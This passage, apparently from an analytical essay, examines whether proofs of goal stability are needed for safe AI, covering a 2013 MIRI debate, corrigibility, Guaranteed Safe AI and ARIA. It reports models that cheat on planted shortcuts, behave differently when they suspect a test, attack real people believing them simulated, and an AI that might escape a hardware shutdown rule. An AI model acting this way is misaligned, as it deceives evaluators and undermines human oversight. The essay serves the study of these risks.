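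A reader who had skimmed the paper objected on LessWrong's page for *AI Safety* that the example fits Yudkowsky's proposals very poorly, because the main measure that safety advocates ask for is a halt, which would keep the climber on the ground. That fairly describes what Yudkowsky came to advocate, but it doesn't defend a proof meant to let the AI continue. Cappelen and colleagues give a more useful example, in which handles are fixed to the cliff. The handles help the climber go higher, but she can also grab them as she falls. If someone could write a proof that an AI will always obey an order to shut down, it might serve both purposes.

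#### Failures worse than extinction

The formula also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, so it leaves out the worry that a nearly Friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering suggests that, because of such near misses, the benefit of alignment research may fall before it rises.

Yudkowsky answered this worry in the comments on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, writing that "most math kills you quietly, neatly, and cleanly", apart from some very speculative exceptions. If he is right, a proved but wrong goal usually leads to extinction, just as an unproved one does. The size of the exception still matters. Suppose the proof brings a 36% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of one worse than extinction. The gamble is worth taking only if the bad future is less than 36 times as bad as the good one is good. Some people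 would accept that and others wouldn't, even if they agreed on the probabilities.

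## Could testing have given the same assurance?

The calculations in favour of proof depended heavily on giving a self-improving AI without proofs a near-zero chance of keeping its goal through a billion changes. Testing is the obvious way to raise that chance. If designers could test each change and keep only the ones that work, the AI might have a decent chance of keeping its goal.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued about this with three sceptics on 27 October 2013, about three weeks after Muehlhauser published his slogan. The sceptics were Karnofsky, who had called the meeting; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning; and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later became chief executive of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, put the transcript online as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

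### Which parts need rigour

Steinhardt doubted that designers must build safety in from the ground up. He thought that the more technical research people did on safety, the later in the design they could add it. Amodei asked about a hypothetical Google vision system that learns statistically and whose inner workings nobody can describe exactly. He wanted to know whether an AI that used it would already be unsafe.

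Yudkowsky was mostly happy for an AI to include a part that only formed beliefs about what a camera saw, provided that people understood its learning algorithm. He was more nervous about parts that choose actions directly, and most nervous about parts that choose changes to the AI itself. His example was a component that generates strategies at random, runs them in simulation and keeps whichever worked best the last thousand times. If that component also decided how to rewrite the AI, he thought it might take another 50 years of research to get anything useful out of the result.

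Yudkowsky treated beliefs and goals differently because "reality bites back" against false beliefs. A program that thinks objects fall upwards makes bad predictions, which its working parts can detect. But if a tenth of its goal changes, the program can't detect the error from anything it observes. He therefore expected finding the right rule for what the AI should value to be only 10% of the work. The other 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that this rule kept working as the AI improved itself.

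### A thousand draws from a barrel

Steinhardt had the impression that Yudkowsky didn't trust statistical guarantees at all. Yudkowsky answered that he did trust them, but only for what they guarantee. If a barrel's contents never change, each draw is independent, and 1,000 draws go well, he would put the chance of the next draw failing at less than 1 in 1,000.

His figure agrees with the rule of succession, a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Before the first draw, treat every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After *n* draws without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is

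1/(*n* + 2),

which for 1,000 draws is 1 in 1,002.

A more cautious tester would ask how bad the barrel could be without making the clean record surprising. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean draws is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

From the tests, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 1,000, we would need about 3,000 random tests with no failures.

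Both figures are tiny for a single draw but far too high for a billion draws. Under Laplace's assumption, the chance that the next *m* draws all go well after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 clean draws, the chance of another 1,000 is about 50%, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. A team would need about 30 billion clean tests to show by testing alone that each change carries a risk below one in ten billion. Even a risk of one in ten billion per change adds up to almost 10% over a billion changes.

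When Steinhardt asked about a 99.999% guarantee, Yudkowsky said he would gladly take it. But he distrusted claims that a complex system had a 90% chance of working once all its parts had been tested. He argued that anyone who could really reach 90% could reach 99.99999% with slightly more effort, and he didn't believe that statistical testing could reach 90%.

The first half of that argument is doubtful. With the 100 ways of getting a goal wrong imagined earlier, a team that misses each mistake with probability one in a thousand has about a 90% chance of catching them all. To raise that chance to 99.99999%, it would have to miss each with probability one in a billion. Making each miss a million times less likely would take much more than slightly more effort.

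### When the contents of the barrel change

Yudkowsky's main objection to testing was that a superintelligent AI would operate under different conditions from those in which its makers had tested it. They would have observed it while it was weak, and by the time they relied on it as a strong AI, many conditions they had never been able to vary would have changed.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that 95% of an AI's future decisions resemble its tests, where its failure rate is 1 in 1,002, and that it fails in half of the decisions that are new in kind. Its overall failure rate is

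0.95 × 1/1,002 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6%.

Running a million clean tests instead of a thousand reduces the first term to almost zero, but the total is still 2.5%. More tests of the familiar kind can't reduce the second term or show how large it is.

Yudkowsky's example was an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, so it does that 10,000 times. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything in tiny smiley faces. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought it had a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smiley face perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they knew what it had done but not what it was trying to do.

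The example counts against testing, but it is weak support for proofs of goal stability. The AI's goal is to produce smiles throughout, so a proof that its goal never changes would have been valid but useless. A goal written down where the programmers could read it might have saved them. The institute's proofs required such a goal, but people can want a readable goal without also wanting a proof about it.

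Steinhardt's better objection was that the world changes all the time, and an AI that breaks whenever it does wouldn't get far enough to be dangerous. He pointed to the brain, where almost no decision comes from a single place and the rest keeps working if a surgeon removes a part. On this view, designers who want a capable AI will have to make it robust to new conditions anyway. Yudkowsky agreed that these small changes and the large one, when an AI passes human ability, were similar problems at a deep enough level, and said this was why there was any hope. But he expected the large one to change many things at once, and he thought that human brains already misfire outside the surroundings they evolved in, for instance among foods full of corn syrup.

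Amodei suggested that most AIs capable of ending the world might first fail at something else, since an AI with hidden flaws in its assumptions would often not work. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but said that an unsafe AI could still work. The greenhouse program that checks only the average temperature illustrates his point, because it works well as software.

However, a test with the north heater switched off would catch it at once. The practical strength of Steinhardt's position is that testers can deliberately choose unusual conditions like this one. But they can choose only conditions they think of and can create, and nobody can yet set up a trial in which the AI is far cleverer than its testers.

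### Theorems about reasoning

Everyone agreed that a general AI would be far harder to make reliable than any existing machine. Amodei summed up the dispute as whether people should respond to the complexity of such a system by trying harder to get formal guarantees, or by moving away from them and thinking in statistical terms.

Yudkowsky said that logic is well suited to transistors but poorly suited to the outside world, which is uncertain. He wanted theorems about how the AI reasons, not about what will happen. If an AI runs a greenhouse, for example, no one can prove that there will be no frost tonight, but somebody might prove that the program will give less weight to a thermometer whose readings keep differing from those of the ones beside it.

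His model was Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs from evidence. Exact updating takes too much computation for any real machine, so he suggested proving that the AI approximates it. He doubted that this was possible either, and proposed instead to prove that each change could be *expected* to improve the AI's reasoning without adding an independent chance of error. The step that approves changes to the AI's code would then always work, even though the AI's beliefs would be only probable.

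Muehlhauser compared the whole job to sending a robot to Mars. Engineers test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of others, and duplicate the hardware so that cosmic rays don't ruin the mission. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because space is so empty that little unexpected can happen to the robot. He said that the extra work an AI needs should not rely entirely on theorem-proving, and Muehlhauser answered that even the Mars rover's designers don't rely on it entirely. They disagreed less than it seemed, since Muehlhauser wanted proof, testing and redundancy together. He thought testing would provide less of the assurance for a superintelligence because its circumstances would change so much.

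A theorem can also remain true but lose its relevance when circumstances change. Yudkowsky posed the problem of a self-modifying AI that keeps its own shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed running any program with an added rule that it must stop within 1,000 steps whenever a certain input turns to 1. People who verify software could probably prove that the program would follow this rule. Yudkowsky objected that this is a property of the machine the AI runs on, and that the AI would build itself another machine without it as soon as it could.

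The group also discussed checking an AI by looking inside it, rather than by proof or by testing its behaviour. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because people had found it easier to make an AI's internal workings transparent. Amodei thought the whole disagreement centred on transparency. Karnofsky wanted to wait until there were more advanced AI systems to experiment on before trying to settle such questions by theory.

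### Models that suspect a test

Researchers have now begun to measure how well tests predict what AI systems do in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an AI agent must decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. They compared six models' success in safety tests with their success at similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting them in opposite directions.

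So the tests erred on the side of caution, at least for these models, but other results are less comforting. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a planted shortcut that counts as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice told it, in one added line, that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw that nobody had planted. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

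The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how developers use one AI to watch another's actions and reasoning so they can stop it before it does harm. Such monitoring could catch some of what tests miss, but AISI found that several of the properties it depends on are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

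The barrel calculation could be far too optimistic if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model detects such signs in 96% of trials and always behaves well when it does, and that 1,000 tests turn up no failures. Only about 40 of those tests show how it behaves when it detects no signs of a test. With no failures in 40 tests, the rule of succession gives a failure rate of 1 in 42, and the 95% upper bound is about 7%, up from 0.3% with 1,000 tests.

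But a model that wonders whether it is in a test may still act as it otherwise would, as Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest. For Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, it is unclear how much awareness of a test changes behavior. In another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic used tools for reading the model's internal states and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how the choices would have differed without that awareness.

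A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during a security evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to believe nothing is real.

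Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that testing has limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may detect tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, each of which has gaps.

This evidence supports Yudkowsky's premise that the inputs an AI receives in testing differ from those it receives in use. The difference appeared well before anyone built the kind of AI he had in mind. A valid theorem about every possible input would avoid this weakness, because it would hold whether or not the AI suspected it was being tested. But it may not be possible to prove such a theorem about these models, whose goals nobody wrote down. A test can also fail to predict behaviour without that behaviour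 being disastrous. Experiments and tools for looking inside a model exposed these gaps, which is roughly what Karnofsky and Amodei had hoped for.

### Fox's sixteen per cent

The dispute over partial safety had come up nine months before the meeting, when Joshua Fox compared two research plans in the LessWrong discussion of the institute's strategy. One has a 10% chance of producing a completely safe method. The other has a 40% chance of producing a method that is 40% safe. The chances of a good outcome are

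0.10 × 1 = 0.10 and 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16,

so the modest plan wins.

Yudkowsky replied that such a method has about zero chance of being safe. If the chance is 1%, Fox's second figure falls from 0.16 to 0.004. With Fox's other numbers unchanged, the modest plan is better only if its method has more than a 25% chance of being safe.

Someone unsure whether Yudkowsky is right can let *c* be the chance that he is and the method is worthless, and otherwise keep Fox's 40%. The modest plan is then worth 0.16 × (1 − *c*), which is more than the ambitious plan's 0.10 as long as *c* is below 37.5%. The 0.10 figure assumes that the ambitious plan delivers complete safety. If a proved AI has a 36% chance of turning out well, as in the earlier illustration, the ambitious plan is worth only 0.036, and the modest plan is worth more with any method that is more than 9% safe.

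### The necessity claim seen from outside

Yudkowsky's reply to Fox applied the necessity claim to one plan. No one has proved that claim. It rests on an informal argument with at least five premises: the AI will change itself an enormous number of times; without proofs, each change carries a risk that testing can't make small enough; a corrupted goal will stay corrupted; a powerful AI with a corrupted goal will be disastrous; and nothing else, such as readable internals or safeguards outside the AI, can substitute for proofs.

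If every step of that argument holds, failure is practically certain. But a person who is 90% sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, sure that all five hold. To be 99% sure, they would need about 99.8% confidence in each step. The recent evidence makes the second step more plausible than it was in 2013, at least for tests of behaviour, but it adds much less support for the others.

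Yudkowsky was less certain in the conversation than "definitely" suggests. He thought it possible, though fairly unlikely, that self-modification was the wrong way to approach AI. When Steinhardt described an AI that answers questions and has no goals, Yudkowsky said that people might manage to build one, but that it would take 50 years longer than Friendly AI. He also said there were very few things he thought people couldn't do in 200 years. So he seems to have believed that the alternatives were possible but would come too late. Muehlhauser likewise said that many approaches would be open if the whole world agreed to stop building AI. The time available depends on competitors and governments, and we should be much less confident in forecasts about them than in forecasts about code.

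His estimate that unproved methods are about 0% safe also came from examining many proposals and finding a fatal flaw in each. That record is real evidence, but by his own standard it applies only to proposals of the kind he examined. Most were sketches of machines that no one could yet build, written by people who hadn't thought about the subject for long. They tell us little about methods that researchers can try on working systems.

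Anyone who isn't nearly certain of the necessity claim has to compare trying for a proof with other uses of the same effort. If the claim has a 59% chance of being true, and an unproved AI has no chance of turning out well if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, the overall chance for an unproved AI is about 8%. If a team also tries for a proof, with Fox's 10% chance of finishing in time and a 36% chance of success if it does, and otherwise launches without one, the figure rises to about 11%. But if the same effort could have raised the 20% to 30% through better tests or better tools for looking inside the AI, the chance without trying for a proof would have been about 12%.

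## Do MIRI and later advocates of proof still expect this?

Theory was MIRI's main work from 2013 until about 2017. But in the plan it published in December 2014, MIRI expected less from proof than the slogan of the year before had implied. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a research agenda by MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that extensive testing and a gut feeling would not be enough for a machine smarter than its makers. People also needed a "formal understanding" of why it should behave well, which meant knowing exactly what problem the system should solve and why this particular system would solve it. They worked on the first part because the second required a practical design, which nobody had yet.

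They illustrated the danger with a 2002 experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Its design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have produced this design. A proof about the simulated circuit would also have left out the radio signals.

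Soares and Fallenstein called program verification "absolutely crucial" but left it to others because many people were already studying it. They focused on how a machine could judge a successor smarter than itself. They thought an AI might need "something akin to formal verification" for risky self-modifications, even if it did most of its reasoning with probabilities. They treated formal logic and the Löbian obstacle as a starting point, and expected practical agents to reason under logical uncertainty instead.

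### Planning for mistakes

In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein assumed that people would make mistakes in early systems. So they wanted "corrigible" agents, which reason as if they might be dangerously flawed and therefore let people correct them. Their test case was an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, but has no incentive to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it. They knew of a partial solution but no satisfactory one.

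Corrigibility addresses the argument-flaw objection more directly than a better proof does, because it lowers P(*X*|¬*A*), the chance that a flaw in the safety case leads to catastrophe. Careful proof lowers P(¬*A*), the chance that the safety case has a flaw.

It also conflicts with goal stability. In 2010 the institute found it reassuring that agents with most goals would protect those goals, as Gandhi refuses the pill. By 2014 Soares and Fallenstein were treating the same tendency as a danger, because an agent with a wrong goal would protect that too. If the greenhouse program's goal is the right average temperature, it has a reason to stop its owners from restoring the check on every bed. Proving that it will never change its goal would then also prove that it will keep resisting them.

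The necessity claim became milder as well. Muehlhauser had written that an unproved AI "definitely won't work". Soares and Fallenstein wrote that if people built a superintelligence using poorly understood methods, it was "unlikely that such systems could then be aligned with human interests". They also softened their own wording between versions of the agenda. In the first, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), they wrote that "it is crucial that the theory come first", but in the later version they wrote that only "certain theoretical insights" must come first.

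In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2015) asked for "an unusually high level of confidence" in a superintelligent design before anyone tests it online. The commenter jacob_cannell thought MIRI was looking for exact solutions in a field where everything is an approximation. He suggested starting with a population of 100 childlike AIs and propagating the safest designs as they grew more intelligent. Soares replied that MIRI did not expect exact solutions. He hoped for new tools like the probabilistic models developed by Judea Pearl and others, which he said had replaced a whole class of improvised rules. jacob_cannell answered that those models had taken over only a few fields. He also said that neural networks were now replacing hand-written rules almost everywhere, and the next decade proved him right about that.

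### Too slow for the deadline

MIRI wanted AI whose inner workings people could inspect. Its page *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* gave "precisely specified decision algorithms, not genetic algorithms" as an example. In 2017 MIRI began a largely unpublished project to find new foundations for such AI. The project avoided methods like gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.

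Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He gave one reason for losing hope, "a sense that we were moving too slowly", given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

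Goal-stability proofs belonged mostly to the older line of research, so this was not a verdict on them. MIRI continued to support that older work on a smaller scale. But the proofs needed an AI with a readable design, and the 2017 project was MIRI's attempt to make one possible. Without that project, there was no obvious system to which the theorems could apply.

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced a larger change in strategy. He wrote in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI considered it "very unlikely" that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that MIRI would probably put policy and communications before research from then on. Some of his colleagues had found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, which made it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AI with few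 or no new ideas. In a late 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away. The public had meanwhile taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave the same two reasons: less hope of solving alignment "in time" and more hope of an international agreement. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was writing that the work "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

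Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, disagreed in a footnote to his statement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. One reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them from similar starting points, and thought so few attempts were weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. By comparison, physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

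Yudkowsky and Soares were more pessimistic. According to another footnote, both believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance its intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter people who would follow.

MIRI did not name the fallibility of proofs as a reason for changing course in either 2020 or January 2024. It also did not make a proof the condition for resuming AI development. Bourgon wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's knowledge and "justified confidence" in its understanding had drastically changed.

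### What Yudkowsky and Soares said in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's website, they answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They are not asking humanity to wait for a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good, which they think is "probably not possible even in principle". Even if it were possible, they doubt it would be worthwhile.

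Their example is the rowhammer attack. Suppose someone proves, from the circuit diagram and the theory of transistors, that a program cannot change memory cell 2. The program can still alter cell 2 without writing to it, by rapidly changing cells 1 and 3 on either side, which disturbs cell 2 electrically.

Most of this is consistent with what the institute said before 2013, since it had never expected to prove that the world would turn out well. The example is more of a departure, because Yudkowsky's case for exact methods had relied on chips being predictable. If cell 2 held part of an AI's goal, the goal could change even if every rewrite obeyed the theorem. Engineers can add the disturbance to their description of the chip only after somebody discovers it.

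In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed". In 2025 he and Soares still expected everyone to die if people rushed ahead at "this level of knowledge and ability", but they said that knowledge was missing, without mentioning a theorem. They didn't discuss goal-stability proofs separately, so they neither repeated the claim that proofs are necessary nor withdrew it.

Nobody has refuted the idea that such proofs would lower the risk. The closest summary of MIRI's own reasons is that the work was too hard for the time available. Trained AI systems are a large part of why time was short, and they also lack the written-down goal that the proofs required, so the difficulty of the work and its being overtaken by trained systems are not really separate explanations. A long international halt, which MIRI now asks for, would give researchers time to return to the problem.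 A few never left it, including Demski and his co-authors, whose theorems on self-modification date from 2025.

### Checking the action instead of the goal

Later advocates of proof mostly want to verify what an AI does, or the code it writes, rather than its goals. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the hardware's safety rules. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. A neural network could help to discover the program and the proof, but the deployed program would usually not be a neural network.

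This avoids the problem of finding a goal inside a trained network, but Tegmark and Omohundro promise so much that their position is harder to defend. They call their approach the only path to guaranteed control, and write that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They also say that breaking the hardware's rules would be "provably physically impossible". MIRI had written in 2013 that no system is "provably secure" in the strongest sense, and rowhammer shows why "physically" is a mistake.

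In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that a person needs only a proof checker of about 300 lines of Python to trust code and proofs too long to read. Such a checker can confirm a proof that the code follows a safety rule, but not that the rule itself is adequate.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described a broader family of methods. Its co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who has also proposed bounding the probability that an AI's action causes harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) explains the three parts of the approach. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. The guarantee can be a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that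 part of a system will exceed 15°C. A weaker version guarantees only that the calculation will approach a correct bound if it runs for long enough.

A figure of 1% sounds like an allowance for error, but it is still internal confidence, because it assumes that the world model is right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model or the specification has a serious flaw, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk could then be as high as

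0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%,

and most of that comes from outside the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach is more careful than Tegmark and Omohundro's language because it can express uncertainty about the world, but the bound alone does not cover a flaw in the argument.

### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson pressed this point in 2024 in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of the critiques that Ammann answers. He argued that any guarantee would concern a severely simplified picture of the world, and that even this would require detailed data about the world's starting state. Engineers who verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars proved that the program would run as designed, but not that the lander would land or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the program. Dickson said rough estimates of failure rates would be much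 more reasonable, but he thought the advocates were promising rates of 0%.

Ammann agreed that the guarantees are about a model. Her main reply was that a model can be vague and still be true. A greenhouse model could predict that a bed will stay between 19 and 23 degrees tonight, rather than at exactly 21.3. If the range is right, a proof based on it holds without complete data about every draught. She gave the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation. The contact between the ball and soft rubber was hard to model, but simulating it with three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledged that this shortcut has no certified limit on its error.

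It is difficult to make the range narrow enough to be useful while keeping it wide enough to be true. A forecast of between −50 and 60 degrees is safe but useless for predicting frost. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible for the systems in question.

Ammann replied to the charge of promising 0% that Dickson had overlooked everything between certainty and a mere estimate, such as a proved upper limit on a probability. Ammann's reply is a fair reading of the 2024 paper, though Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro well. Whether a limit of 1% is good enough depends on whether someone is trying to cause the failure. It may be excellent for an ordinary breakdown, but if an attacker can try a DNA synthesiser 100 times, with an independent 1% chance of getting a pathogen each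 time, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

Dickson also doubted that guarantees could last long. Ammann thought short ones could still be valuable if the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode whenever nobody can renew them. One method pairs a complex controller with a simple one. In a greenhouse, the complex controller could take any action as long as an ordinary thermostat could still take over and save all the plants. This works only where a simple backup can undo the damage, which is doubtful for an AI that influences people.

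Ammann's last line of defence is to monitor the system in use and switch to the backup if events depart from the model's predictions. The same critic thought monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Monitoring can still help if the guarantee is conditional. In the calculation above, monitoring that cut the chance of catastrophe after a flaw from 50% to 10% would lower the total chance from 5.9% to 1.9%. But a monitor that looks for failed predictions can't detect a bad specification, because the harm such a specification allows can happen exactly as predicted.

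Ammann wrote that every strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions "which could be wrong", and that her approach at least makes them explicit. She argued that it deserved serious investment, but did not claim that it would definitely succeed. Her position is close to MIRI's hedged view of 2013, without the claim of necessity.

### The British programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has made such an investment. David Dalrymple, its programme director and first author of the 2024 paper, gave the reasons in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023). He expected testing to be too unreliable for AI that can exploit situations beyond human experience, and called proof a "critical but underexplored foundation" for verifying it. Fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned proof or similar methods. But he wrote that formally verifying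 fully general AI "may be impossible". He suggested using such AI to help write precise specifications for ambitious tasks, then to produce solutions that people can certify.

ARIA reorganised its research areas in August 2026 and moved this one into a larger area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The agency says in a note added to Dalrymple's document that the original beliefs still hold, that the remit continues in full and that the change affected no active funding.
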